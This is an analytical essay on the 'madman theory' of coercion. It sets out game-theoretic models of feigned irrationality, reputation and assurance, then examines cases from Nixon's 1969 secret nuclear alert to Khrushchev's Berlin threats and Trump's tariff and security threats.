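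According to McManus, "The Political Uses of Madness" describes two ways a blackmailer can appear mad. He may seem unpredictable, so that the opponent thinks he is "at least 1% likely to do anything". Or he may be consistent and calculating but have abnormal payoffs, for instance because he doesn't care about the costs of war or sees anything less than total victory as worthless. Scott (2005), in *The "Madman" Rhetoric of Richard Nixon*, quotes Ellsberg's view that a reputation for "erratic, senseless, schizoid behavior" can be useful.

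A 1 per cent chance of disaster is too small to deter B, but it would be enough if disaster were ten times as bad for B. Ellsberg therefore thought unpredictability was most useful against a target that would tolerate only a very small risk of war. Abnormal payoffs can be a stronger deterrent than unpredictability. If B is convinced that A would rather suffer disaster than lose the prize, B will be certain that A would punish resistance, and will resist only if its own preferences are just as extreme.

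### What the theorists meant and what they recommended

People often trace madman theory back to the Renaissance writer Niccolò Machiavelli, who said in his *Discourses on Livy* that it can be very wise to simulate madness. His example was Lucius Junius Brutus, who pretended to be a fool so that the kings of Rome would leave him alone until he had a chance to overthrow them. Brutus wanted to look harmless, whereas someone using a madman strategy needs to look dangerous.

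Herman Kahn's phrase "the rationality of irrationality" covers both commitment and pretence. It can be rational to commit in advance to doing something that would be irrational when the time came, or to make others think you are likely to do it. Kahn saw that the tactic breaks down when both sides use it.

Schelling objected to treating irrationality as a single scale, because people can be irrational in many ways. They may have inconsistent values, miscalculate, or be unable to receive a message. A group may also behave erratically because its members want different things. Some of these defects are useful in a conflict. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals sometimes cultivate a careless attitude to injury, which makes them hard to threaten and helps them threaten staff.

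A defect can protect someone from threats as well as help him make them. Schelling pointed out that a person could evade extortion by drugging himself, getting a court to freeze his assets, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Though this seems cruel to the victims, it gave pirates less reason to threaten them. So A's madman strategy may fail because B is mad too, or has made itself unable to comply.

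Ellsberg did not mean any of this as advice to act mad. According to McManus, he wrote in his memoirs that he had never thought the approach advisable under any circumstances, and he told her that he had meant his theory as a warning about how America's adversaries might behave. His denial is not just hindsight, because he had complained to Harvard's student newspaper at the time about its report of his lecture of 24 March. In that letter, *To the Editors of the CRIMSON*, he said that all six lectures were abstract analysis of threats in bargaining, and that he had drawn no policy implications for the Berlin crisis from the example of Munich.

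In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball similarly wrote that, as far as he could tell, none of the strategists around Harvard and RAND advocated a madman strategy in the late 1950s. Henry Kissinger, who heard two of Ellsberg's lectures at his Harvard seminar, argued against deliberate ambiguity in his 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*. He thought an enemy left to guess might conclude that the United States didn't intend to resist at all. Kimball says Kissinger changed his mind when he worked for Nixon.

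Schelling said that it can be rational to wish oneself not altogether rational, because being less than fully rational can help in certain conflicts. This doesn't show that a government could fake irrationality or would be wise to try.

### When an erratic act convinces the target

If A is sane but wants to seem mad, it has to do something that B will take as evidence of madness. Suppose B initially thinks that 5 per cent of actors in A's position are mad. Before the dispute, A does something erratic, such as tearing up an agreement in a rage. Suppose also that mad actors always do such things and sane ones do them 40 per cent of the time.

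Out of 1,000 such actors, 50 are mad and 950 are sane. All 50 mad ones act erratically, and so do 380 of the sane ones. B knows that A is one of these 430, so the chance that A is mad has risen to 50/430, or 11.6 per cent, which is above the break-even point of 1/11. An attempt on the prize is now worth 10 − 110 × 0.116, or about −2.8, so B stays away.

The trick works only because the other 570 sane actors don't try it. If acting erratically had no downside, they all would, since it might save them a prize worth 10. B would then see all 1,000 actors behaving erratically, and its estimate that any one of them is mad would stay at 5 per cent. Trying to take the prize would be worth 10 − 5.5 = 4.5, so B would do it. The bluff would fail for every sane actor, and B would run into disaster with the 50 who are truly mad because erratic behaviour would no longer set them apart.

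B's estimate falls to 1/11 when 500 sane actors imitate the 50 mad ones, so the strategy can work until about 53 per cent of sane actors use it. The others need a reason not to use it. For example, 570 sane actors might lose more than 10 in allies, trade or votes if they looked unstable, while the 380 who act erratically would lose less.

If everyone loses the same amount by acting erratically, the gain disappears. Suppose any sane actor loses 2 by doing so. More of them will imitate as long as they gain more than they lose, until 500 imitate and B is indifferent between staying away and making an attempt. In equilibrium, B then stays away one time in five, so a sane imitator gains 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average, which exactly offsets the loss.

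The figures also show why talking about the strategy is unwise. If A's advisers praise madman theory in public, B may decide that sane actors behave erratically 80 per cent of the time instead of 40. The erratic actors would then include 760 sane ones and 50 mad ones, so the same outburst would raise B's estimate only to 50/810, or 6.2 per cent, which isn't enough to keep B away.

B's starting estimate of the share of such actors who are mad matters as much as A's pretence. If that estimate had been 10 per cent, B would have stayed away even if every sane actor had pretended to be mad. At 5 per cent, A doesn't need to pretend if it will accept half the prize, because B's critical risk for that division is only 4.5 per cent.

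### Reputations built over many disputes

In a series of disputes, A can also build a reputation by carrying out threats. Two papers from 1982 analysed this mathematically: *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, by the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. Both started from the economist Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox.

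A chain has a store in each of 20 towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a shop. The chain makes 2 in any town where the rival stays out. If the rival opens, the chain can either share the market, which earns the chain 0 and the rival 0.5, or start a price war, which costs the chain 1 and the rival 0.5. A rival will therefore stay out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not.

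If everyone knows that the chain cares only about profit, it can't frighten off later rivals by fighting the first few, though that seems the obvious strategy. The chain will share the market in the twentieth and last town, because no rivals are left to frighten. The rivals can work this out, so a price war in the nineteenth town wouldn't deter the twentieth rival, and the chain will share the nineteenth market too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, back to the first.

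A small doubt overturns this result. Suppose the rivals think there is a 5 per cent chance that the chain's owner loves price wars and will always fight. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, a rival stays out if that chance exceeds 0.5^n, where n is the number of towns left, including its own. The threshold is 3.1 per cent with five towns left and 6.25 per cent with four, so a 5 per cent chance keeps out the first 16 rivals. If one of the first 15 opened a shop by mistake, even an ordinary chain would fight, since sharing the market once would prove that it was ordinary. The seventeenth rival opens a shop because it expects a price war with a probability of 40 per cent, which is low enough to make opening worthwhile.

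With 100 towns, the same 5 per cent suspicion would keep out 96 rivals. The number of towns matters because a sane chain has more to protect when many rivals are still to come, and the rivals know it. They stay out mainly because they expect a sane chain to imitate a mad one.

This is hard to apply to threats of disaster. A price war costs the chain 1, and each rival it frightens off is worth 2. In the dispute over the prize, A loses 100 if disaster happens, so it would need to save more than ten later prizes to make up for carrying out its threat once. After a nuclear war there might be no later disputes at all. A therefore has to build its reputation in smaller ways, by breaking agreements or using a little force, and B has to judge whether someone reckless about small things would also be reckless about this one.

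### Bargaining with someone who may never yield

*Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), by the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul, shows how a similar doubt works when both sides are trying to outlast each other. Suppose two sides are dividing 100, and the money loses 5 per cent of its value to them with each month of delay. Each side may be an obstinate type that demands 60 and never accepts less, and an ordinary bargainer can pretend to be that type.

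An ordinary bargainer can concede now and get 40, or wait in the hope of getting 60. By waiting a month it loses 5 per cent of 40, which is 2, but it gains 20 if the other side concedes. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the other side has at least a 10 per cent chance of conceding each month. In equilibrium, each ordinary side concedes at that rate. The longer a side holds out, the more likely it is that it really is obstinate. If its opponent initially sees a 5 per cent chance of this, the opponent becomes certain after about 30 months, or after about 46 months if the initial chance is 1 per cent.

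These two dates must be the same in equilibrium, because an ordinary bargainer has no reason to keep waiting once it is sure that the other side will never yield. So the side with the weaker reputation must give in at the start with enough probability to make the dates equal. Suppose one side is thought 5 per cent likely to be obstinate and the other 1 per cent. The weaker side then gives in immediately with probability 80 per cent. If it doesn't, the chance that it is obstinate rises from 1 per cent to 5, the same as the other side's.

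If the stronger side is ordinary, it can expect 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, while an ordinary bargainer on the weaker side can expect 40. Although both sides are very probably sane, a difference of four percentage points in how likely each is thought to be irrational largely determines the outcome.

If each side's suspicion of the other starts at 5 per cent, neither has an advantage and neither gives in at once. Each ordinary side can expect only 40, rather than the 50 it would get from an even split, and the remaining 20 is lost to delay.

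McManus mentions two recent models that also support madman theory. In one, by Andrew Little and Thomas Zeitzoff, preferences evolve over generations, and evolution may favour "irrationally tough" types that reject low offers even when fighting would leave them worse off, because they get better bargains. In the other, by Avidit Acharya and Edoardo Grillo, a crazy player makes unreasonable offers and always picks the most aggressive option, and a rational leader can sometimes gain by imitating such a player.

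McManus cautions that these two models rest on narrow definitions of madness and particular assumptions about bargaining. So do the older models. In each of them, the mad type follows a simple rule that everybody knows, and anyone who gives way is safe. The owner who loves price wars leaves a town alone if the rival stays out, and the obstinate bargainer signs as soon as it gets its 60.

### Why a target that gives way must expect to be safe

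When A threatens B, A also has to assure B that the threat won't be carried out if B complies. If A is mad, B may not be able to count on this. McManus argues that a reputation for madness can strengthen a threat while weakening the assurance.

In the dispute over the prize, let m be the chance that A is mad, and s the chance that a mad A strikes even if B leaves the prize alone. As before, a mad A always strikes if B tries to take the prize, and a sane A never strikes.

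1. An attempt on the prize is worth 10(1 − m) − 100m to B, which is 10 − 110m.
2. Leaving the prize alone is worth −100ms.
3. B leaves it alone if −100ms is greater than 10 − 110m, which means that s must be less than 1.1 − 0.1/m.

After A's erratic act, m is 11.6 per cent, so B does better to take the prize if it thinks a mad A would strike a compliant B more than about 24 per cent of the time (s > 0.24). B gives way only if the overall risk of being struck afterwards is at most 2.8 per cent. This risk has the same effect as the accident rate considered earlier.

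| Chance that A is mad | B gives way only if a mad A would strike a compliant B less often than |
|---|---|
| 9.1% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 11.6% | 24% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 90% |

If A seems only just mad enough, its threat therefore works only if B has almost no doubt about A's promise. B can have more doubt and still give way when m is higher, because it is more afraid of what will happen if it resists. But B's position also gets much worse. If m is 20 per cent and s is 50 per cent, B still gives way, and its average payoff is −10. In Ellsberg's game B can only comply or resist, but a real government in that position would look for other options, such as new weapons or allies.

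B also has less reason to comply when it expects more demands. Suppose that B holds two prizes worth 10 each, and that A demands one now and B expects A to demand the other next year. Assume for simplicity that even a mad A leaves B alone if B gives way. Surrendering both prizes is worth 0 to B. If B refuses at once, it keeps both prizes when A is sane and suffers disaster when A is mad, so refusing is worth 20(1 − m) − 100m. B will therefore refuse unless m is above 20/120, or 16.7 per cent, which is higher than the 11.6 per cent that was enough to win a single prize. With five prizes, the threshold rises to 33 per cent.

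McManus describes the same problem between states. An opponent who thinks a leader is extreme about everything, rather than about one issue, expects either endless concessions or an eventual fight, and may prefer to fight before the leader gets stronger. In a formal model she developed with Andrew Kydd, a state can attack even after the other side has met its demand. A lower cost of war can make peaceful coercion harder in that model, because the target fears a later conflict and hesitates to give up anything that would weaken it. She also cites the political scientist Alex Weisiger, who argues that opponents of a leader with an unusually aggressive reputation are unlikely to compromise because they don't expect to be secure until that leader is gone.

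B may even decide to attack first. Ellsberg used his idea of critical risk to study this danger between the United States and the Soviet Union, where each side had to choose between waiting and launching an all-out nuclear attack. If peace is valued at 0, and a side would lose 60 by attacking first and 100 if the enemy attacked first, its expected loss from waiting is 100 times the chance of an enemy attack. It therefore prefers to wait as long as that chance is below 60 per cent.

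Ellsberg warned that new weapons could lower the critical risk. His example was unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would do little to deter a surprise attack, because the Soviets could destroy them at the start, but they would make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. If the missiles raised the Soviet loss from such a strike from 100 to 200, the critical risk would fall from 60 per cent to 30. They would also make a first strike more attractive to the United States, so the Soviets would have more reason to expect one.

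If A seems mad, B will think A more likely to attack without provocation, and that likelihood is part of the same calculation. With those figures, B would have no reason to strike first, because a 2.8 per cent chance is far below 60 per cent. But if A's weapons were so exposed that B could destroy nearly all of them by attacking first and lose only 2, B's critical risk would be 2 per cent, and A's show of madness would have given B a reason to attack.

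## What happened when leaders tried to seem mad

Several leaders have tried madman strategies, mostly with poor results. Seitz and Talmadge (2020), in *The Predictable Hazards of Unpredictability*, argue that such threats usually fail because of one of three problems. The target may miss or misread the signal (the signaling problem), understand the threat but not believe it (the credibility problem), or believe the threat but refuse to give way because it doesn't expect a madman to leave it alone even if it does (the assurance problem).

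A threat succeeds only if all three steps work. If each worked half the time, the threat would succeed one time in eight. In the dispute over the prize, a sane A that bluffed at those odds would gain 10/8 = 1.25 on average, provided the bluff was safe. If bluffing meant moving real weapons, A would risk an accident even if B wasn't paying attention, and a risk of about 1.2 per cent would cancel the gain.

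### Nixon's threats over Vietnam

Richard Nixon became president in January 1969 and wanted to end the Vietnam War quickly. Burr and Kimball (2015), who reconstructed his policy from declassified records, say he wanted American and North Vietnamese troops to leave South Vietnam at the same time, which would give the Saigon government a decent chance of surviving for two to five years. Nixon hoped to frighten North Vietnam into agreeing, or to frighten the Soviet Union, which supplied most of North Vietnam's weapons, into pressing it to agree.

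According to H. R. Haldeman, who became Nixon's chief of staff, Nixon explained the method during the 1968 campaign. He called it the Madman Theory and wanted Hanoi to think that he "might do anything to stop the war". The name comes from Haldeman's account, but a Pentagon record from August 1972 supports his description of the strategy. In it, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said the president's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think he might be crazy.

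Nixon believed he had seen this work. He was vice-president in 1953, when, as Republicans later told it, President Dwight Eisenhower ended the Korean War by threatening China with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower repeated the story to President Lyndon Johnson in 1965. When State Department officials checked, they found no record of such a specific threat, only some signals that the Chinese could conceivably have taken as one. Burr and Kimball think other considerations mattered far more to Mao Zedong. Kimball noted in his History News Network article that Nixon also admired Nikita Khrushchev, who Nixon said "scared the hell out of people" by seeming rash and unpredictable.

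Nixon's threats in 1969 began with feints. In February the military's Joint Staff proposed a list of real or pretended preparations meant to make Hanoi fear an attack, including a visit to the Far East by experts in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, passed the list on but gave more weight to its disadvantages. In the spring Nixon had the navy rehearse laying mines, so that Hanoi would expect a blockade of the port of Haiphong. Hanoi conceded nothing, but two investigators for a US Senate subcommittee learned that the navy had shipped 1,000 mines to the Philippines and worried that the administration was about to widen the war.

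In July Nixon warned Hanoi through a French intermediary, Jean Sainteny, that if there was no settlement by 1 November, he would turn to "measures of great consequence and force". Kissinger's staff drew up plans for a short, violent campaign of bombing and mining, and a September draft included nuclear strikes on mountain passes and railway lines. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, describe a meeting later that month at which Kissinger took a prearranged telephone call from Nixon in front of the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Nixon wanted Dobrynin to know that the train had left the station. This was closer to Schelling's kind of threat than to a show of madness, because the danger did not depend on Nixon seeming irrational.

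The deadline passed without an attack. Large anti-war demonstrations were due in Washington in October and November, and Nixon feared that an escalation between them would produce "horrible results" at home. Laird warned him that under the military's version of the plan, the US might lose more than 100 aircraft in five days without a decisive result. *Madman or Mad Genius*, a more recent study, argues that domestic opposition is a significant barrier to madman strategies. In Nixon's case, it helped stop him from carrying out a threat he had already made, and he ordered a secret nuclear alert instead.

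### The alert of October 1969

The alert, officially a "readiness test", ran from 13 to 30 October. In *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered Strategic Air Command, which operated the nuclear bombers, to cancel training flights and put as many bombers as possible back on ground alert. The Soviets were supposed to be able to detect all this, but the order also said that the actions should not be threatening.

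Nixon wanted Moscow to think he might do anything, yet his forces had orders to avoid causing alarm, which was odd for a madman threat. Seitz and Talmadge add that the planners chose measures the American public and US allies wouldn't notice, because Nixon knew both would disapprove. Long-range missiles took no part because they were always on high alert, which left little to change.

The bombers resumed flying on 18 October and stood down again a week later. From 27 to 30 October, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons patrolled over eastern Alaska in an operation called Giant Lance. Aircraft carriers changed their movements, the navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could, and an American destroyer shadowed a Soviet merchant ship. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote that the later actions should intensify the signals. His *Additional Actions for US Military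 Readiness Tests* (Wheeler, 1969) kept to the rule against threatening the Soviets.

Hardly anyone involved knew what the signals meant. Kissinger told Haldeman on 17 October that the activity was meant to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese, and Haldeman wrote this in his diary, but the commanders had to guess. On 6 November, a week after the alert ended, Wheeler complained in a letter to Laird that it was hard to measure success when "the objectives of the test are unknown". He suggested that next time the two of them and the senior commanders should know the goals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes the letter.

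### What Moscow understood

American intelligence watched for a Soviet reaction and found very little. In the CIA's *Possible Communist Reactions to US Military Readiness Tests* (1969), analysts listed a few unusual military movements and judged that only one was clearly related to the alert. Even that one might have been a response to crises in Lebanon and Somalia, or to High Heels, which the Soviets already knew about. High Heels was an annual American exercise that rehearsed nuclear war procedures, and it began on 14 October.

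The case of two Soviet missile ships shows how hard the signal was to read, even for analysts who knew about it. The ships were heading up the Red Sea to an Egyptian port when they turned round on 21 October. They may have been responding to three American warships that had moved to the waters off Somalia as part of the alert, or to events in Somalia itself, where the president had been assassinated six days earlier and a coup took place on the day the ships turned. The CIA concluded that the Soviets were probably reacting in part to the American ships, but as a local matter. It saw no general Soviet alert and no reaction in the press or in diplomacy.

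Historians disagree about how much the Soviet leadership noticed the alert. Seitz and Talmadge cite later interviews in which Soviet policymakers recalled that the status of some American forces had changed but said the Kremlin had no idea why. In 2015, Burr and Kimball reported finding no Soviet evidence that the leadership was aware of it, including in the memoirs of Dobrynin and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko. Both accounts could be right if military officers saw the movements and political leaders attached no importance to them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* adds that the Soviets may not have cared, or may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon thought.

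For the plan to work, Soviet leaders had to notice the alert, connect it with Vietnam, believe that Nixon might use nuclear weapons there, and then persuade an ally to accept terms it had refused for years. The alert had no effect on Moscow's policy or on Hanoi's position at the Paris peace talks.

A clearer signal might not have worked either. Nixon was known as a shrewd and experienced politician, and Seitz and Talmadge doubt anyone would have believed he had suddenly stopped caring about consequences. They quote a Soviet official who said Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly" through alerts and leaks.

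### The danger of an accident

Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judged that the operation produced "the worst of all worlds" because it was both ineffective and dangerous. Strategic Air Command had to relax some of its peacetime safety rules to carry it out. Several safety lapses followed, including a near-accident with a nuclear-armed B-52 on airborne alert. Seitz and Talmadge say that the alert significantly increased the chance of a nuclear detonation, though nobody has put a figure on that chance.

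The Soviets might also have misread what they saw. An official at the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that if they picked up a message about using nuclear weapons from the High Heels exercise while real American forces were standing down and going silent, it "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird wanted to postpone the alert until the exercise was over. Kissinger refused, so the Pentagon limited High Heels to officials in the Washington area. It also decided against extra reconnaissance flights near Soviet territory because they might cause an incident. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a week into the alert, Laird's staff were still asking whether the Soviets had noticed anything and whether the risks were manageable.

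Some of the danger came from the people who carried out the orders. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes officials who fought, ignored or only partly obeyed Nixon's instructions, and commanders who carried out others more vigorously because doing so suited their own organizations. The details of the alert reflected their interests as much as Nixon's strategy. Nixon was a principal whose delegates didn't know what he wanted, and some of them wouldn't have agreed with it.

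Unlike a threat that leaves something to chance, this danger gave Nixon no leverage, because the Soviets either didn't see it or couldn't interpret it.

### Was the alert about China?

State Department historians, who had full access to the classified record, found no definitive explanation for the alert. In their volume on the period, they write that Nixon may have ordered it either as part of the Vietnam plan or to deter a Soviet nuclear attack on China.

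The Chinese explanation is plausible. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and the volume includes intelligence reports that Soviet leaders were considering a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the United States "raised our profile somewhat" to show that it wasn't indifferent to such threats. Nixon said in 1985 that he had needed to let the Soviets know he would not tolerate an attack on China.

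The evidence for Vietnam is more direct, because people wrote it down at the time. Besides Haldeman's diary, a planning paper from 9 October calls for showing the Soviets that the United States was getting ready for any eventuality "on or about 1 November 1969", the deadline Nixon had given Hanoi. Intelligence reports on Soviet reactions are in the Vietnam files at Nixon's presidential library. Nixon could have had both purposes, but Vietnam seems to have been the main one.

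If the alert was meant to deter a Soviet attack on China, it might count as a success, since the Soviet Union did not attack. Kissinger later wrote that uncertainty about the American reaction was a main reason the Soviets held back. But governments rarely explain why they decided against an attack, and the Soviets had other reasons to avoid a nuclear war with China. Before the alert began, the two countries had already agreed to hold border talks, which opened on 20 October. Even if the alert worked, it would be weak evidence for madman theory, because a government that quietly raises its readiness to discourage someone else's nuclear war doesn't look mad.

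### Khrushchev and Saddam Hussein

Khrushchev, Nixon's model, had done badly with similar methods. In 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to accept a new status for West Berlin and threatened war if they refused. He made nuclear threats while drunk at a dinner with Americans. The British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, called him "a madman like Hitler", and John Foster Dulles thought he might well do something irrational. But Nixon, who met him in Moscow as vice-president, decided that the red face and table-pounding were for show.

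Seitz and Talmadge conclude that Western leaders could not believe Khrushchev would deliberately start a nuclear war over Berlin. He also moved medium-range missiles to bases near the city to intimidate Washington, but American intelligence largely missed them. He eventually dropped the deadline and agreed to a summit with Eisenhower.

Khrushchev tried again with John F. Kennedy in 1961. When Kennedy talked about a nuclear exchange that would kill seventy million people in ten minutes, Khrushchev "just looked at me as if to say, 'So what?'" The performance was convincing, but it made Kennedy more determined. Khrushchev then ordered a test of the largest nuclear bomb ever built. By the time his scientists exploded it in late October, he had already dropped his demand and walled off West Berlin.

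The United States had a large nuclear advantage in these years, so a Soviet leader who seemed perfectly sane might have failed too. More narrowly, the case shows that governments didn't give Khrushchev what he wanted even when some of their senior officials thought he was unstable.

Seitz and Talmadge see an assurance problem in the case of the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. They draw on McManus, who argues that President George W. Bush's administration thought Saddam had extreme aims in general, not just in one dispute, so concessions seemed pointless. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and overthrew him. McManus finds a similar pattern in 1986, when President Ronald Reagan ordered air strikes on Libya. Reagan's administration thought the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was irrational in general.

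The United States was far stronger than either country. Seitz and Talmadge acknowledge that this made escalation much easier, and a weaker state with the same fears might have given in. It is also unclear how far either leader was trying to look mad. But the two cases do show that a reputation for madness, however a leader comes by it, can provoke an attack.

### Trump's first term

As a candidate in 2016, Donald Trump said that the United States was "totally predictable" because it announced its troop movements, and that it had to become unpredictable. He was talking about the war against Islamic State, where hiding one's next move makes sense because, as in matching pennies, an opponent who can predict the move can exploit it. His threats against North Korea and Iran were much closer to a madman strategy, because carrying them out could have killed many Americans and their allies.

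In 2017 Trump tried to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons by threatening it with "fire and fury" and telling the United Nations that he might totally destroy the country. Meanwhile, his defense secretary said in Seoul that the goal was not war, his secretary of state said there was no imminent threat of war, and South Korean diplomats worked to arrange a meeting. Trump then met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, three times in 2018 and 2019 and spoke of a "special bond". North Korea continued to expand its nuclear arsenal.

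Allies have undercut such threats before. In 1950, four days after President Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to talk him out of using them. Truman eventually promised to consult the British first. Seitz and Talmadge argue that consulting allies gives them a chance to weaken the threat, but a leader who doesn't tell them risks having them work against him later.

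North Korea tested no nuclear weapons or intercontinental missiles between late 2017 and the end of 2020, which Trump's defenders could cite in his favor. Seitz and Talmadge reply that Kim may not have needed more tests for a while, or may have paused them to get a meeting with Trump. They also concede that Trump was asking for a great deal. North Korea had spent decades on weapons it saw as essential to the regime's survival, and calmer presidents hadn't persuaded it to give them up either.

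Trump left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in May 2018, although inspectors had found that Iran was complying, and imposed harsh sanctions. In January 2020 he ordered the killing of Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian commander. Iran fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and more than two dozen of the troops later received medals for their injuries. Iran also moved closer to being able to build a bomb and made no concessions on its missiles or on the armed groups it supported.

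Trump's threats to Iran were hard to judge because he carried out some and not others. In June 2019 he ordered a strike after Iran shot down an American drone, then called it off at the last minute. He did not retaliate with force after an attack on Saudi oil facilities that September, probably by Iran. Seitz and Talmadge think the most damaging problem was that he could not assure Iran that complying would spare it from sanctions. Iran had kept to one agreement and been sanctioned anyway, so it had little reason to sign another.

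Trump's methods may have worked better when he asked for less. In October 2017, Jonathan Swan reported in Axios that Trump had urged his staff to portray him as a "crazy guy" in a dispute over the trade agreement with South Korea. He wanted his chief trade negotiator to tell the Koreans that Trump might pull out of it at any minute. In 2018, South Korea agreed to limit its steel exports and let in more American cars.

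Trump's threat to leave the trade agreement seems to have been a modest success, but South Korea had good reason to compromise even if it thought he was sane. He had always disliked the agreement, and leaving it would have harmed the United States far less than a war would. He was also introducing a 25 per cent tariff on imported steel, and South Korea won an exemption from it in the same negotiations.

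The case of Andrew Brunson, an American pastor whom Turkey had detained since 2016, is similar. In August 2018 Trump imposed sanctions on two Turkish ministers and doubled tariffs on Turkish steel and aluminium. The lira, already weak, fell sharply. A court released Brunson in October, and the United States lifted the sanctions on the ministers three weeks later.

This threat passed all three of Seitz and Talmadge's tests. Turkey could see it and had no reason to doubt it, because the pressure had already begun. Trump wanted one specific thing, so Turkey also knew how to satisfy him. A reputation for wildness may have made Turkey more worried about what would come next, but the sanctions hurt Turkey far more than they hurt the United States, and that kind of pressure doesn't depend on anyone being irrational.

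### Trump's second term

By November 2025, the Trump administration had spent months repeatedly pausing and reimposing tariffs. That month, Seitz and Talmadge argued in *Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work* that the administration's "strategic uncertainty" was unlikely to produce better deals.

In February 2025 Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on most Canadian goods, and two days later he suspended it for a month. It took effect on 4 March, and on 6 March he exempted goods that met the rules of the North American trade agreement. At various times he complained about drugs, migrants and the trade deficit, and he said that Canada should become an American state. Canada promised more border enforcement but couldn't tell what would satisfy him, and it retaliated with tariffs of its own. Trump had signed the trade agreement himself in his first term, so Canada had little reason to trust a new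 promise from him.

NATO is probably the best example for those who think the approach works. Trump had suggested for years that he might not defend allies who spent too little on their armed forces. In June 2025 the members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national income on defence and related security by 2035, up from an earlier target of 2 per cent. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, gave Trump the credit.

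Trump's pressure very likely contributed to the allies' higher defense spending, but it is hard to say how much his unpredictability did. Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022, and European governments were already spending more. Earlier presidents had asked for the same thing without his threats and got less, but they asked in safer times. To isolate the effect of seeming mad, we would need to know what an equally powerful and demanding president with a steady manner would have achieved in 2025. The allies might also have increased their budgets because they expected to have to defend themselves without the United States. In that case, the doubts Trump raised would have led to more spending but also lost him the allies' trust.

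In June 2025 Trump said that nobody knew what he was going to do about Iran, and a few days later American aircraft bombed three of its nuclear sites. The bombing counts against part of Seitz and Talmadge's 2020 argument, which used his reluctance to escalate as evidence that Iran could discount his threats. But the episode strengthens their point about assurance. Iran had been negotiating with the United States that spring, and Israel attacked it two days before the next round of talks. Another government considering talks with Trump would have to wonder whether the talks would protect it from attack.

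### Announcing the strategy

Trump has talked openly about his methods, which makes a show of madness less convincing. Fortune (2026) adds that such a show works only if it is exceptional. It argues that Nixon seemed dangerous because the American government normally looked orderly, but that people now quote, mock and discuss a president's threats as soon as he makes them, so the threats no longer stand out.

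In the dispute over the prize, each threat that A fails to carry out makes its next one less credible. Suppose B thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that A is mad, and that a mad A carries out half of its threats. The chance of disaster is then 10 per cent, just enough to deter B. Suppose A then threatens someone else, who defies it, and nothing happens. A sane A always backs down and a mad one does so half the time, so the chance that A is mad falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or 11.1 per cent. B now sees only a 5.6 per cent chance that A would carry out its next threat, and tries to take the prize.

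Nixon avoided this by keeping the alert secret, but that also made it harder for the Soviets to notice and interpret. A leader who wants to seem mad has to do something that the target will notice but won't recognize as staged.

However, the objection applies only to a sane leader who is pretending. Seitz and Talmadge note that Trump held extreme views on many issues long before he entered politics, and a target that thinks he means them won't be reassured to hear that he also finds them useful. South Korea made its trade concessions about six months after Axios published the "crazy guy" story, so its negotiators had time to read it first.

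## What statistical studies and survey experiments find about madman reputations

Nixon and Khrushchev may have failed because madman strategies don't work, or because they wanted things that no threat would have won. Case histories can't easily separate the two explanations. Over the past decade a few political scientists have looked for more systematic evidence, and Roseanne McManus has produced much of it.

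### Four kinds of perceived madness

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus classifies leaders by how their opponents expect them to behave rather than by psychiatric diagnosis. If opponents think a leader will attack without weighing the consequences, they will respond in much the same way whether they blame bipolar disorder or poor impulse control.

McManus builds on Ellsberg's distinction by separating leaders who have extreme preferences but calculate rationally from those who sometimes act without calculating, most often because they are angry. She also separates situational madness, which affects only one issue or appears only under provocation, from dispositional madness, a standing trait that affects everything the leader does.

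The table shows how she expects each kind to affect a leader's success in coercion, with the case she chose to illustrate it.

| | Extreme preferences | Departures from rational calculation |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational** | Helpful (Hitler over the Sudetenland) | Potentially helpful (Khrushchev over Berlin) |
| **Dispositional** | Harmful (Saddam Hussein) | Harmful (Muammar Gaddafi) |

The dispute over the prize shows why the predictions differ. If A would clearly rather suffer disaster than lose this prize, and wants nothing else, hardly any opponent would try to take it.

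A leader with a bad temper is less intimidating than one who is certain to attack. Suppose A is normally rational, but trying to take the prize has a 12 per cent chance of making A so angry that it brings on disaster. That risk deters an opponent who values the prize at 10, but not one who values it at 15. McManus similarly argues that some opponents would back down if they were certain a leader would attack, but will defy one who only might.

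If A is hot-tempered by nature, it may also lash out unprovoked, which affects B in the same way as a risk of accidents. If this brings disaster 5 per cent of the time, the threshold for deterring B rises to 13.6 per cent. B then takes the prize, even though defying A is as dangerous as before. A leader with extreme preferences about everything has a different problem, because opponents expect him to follow each demand with another.

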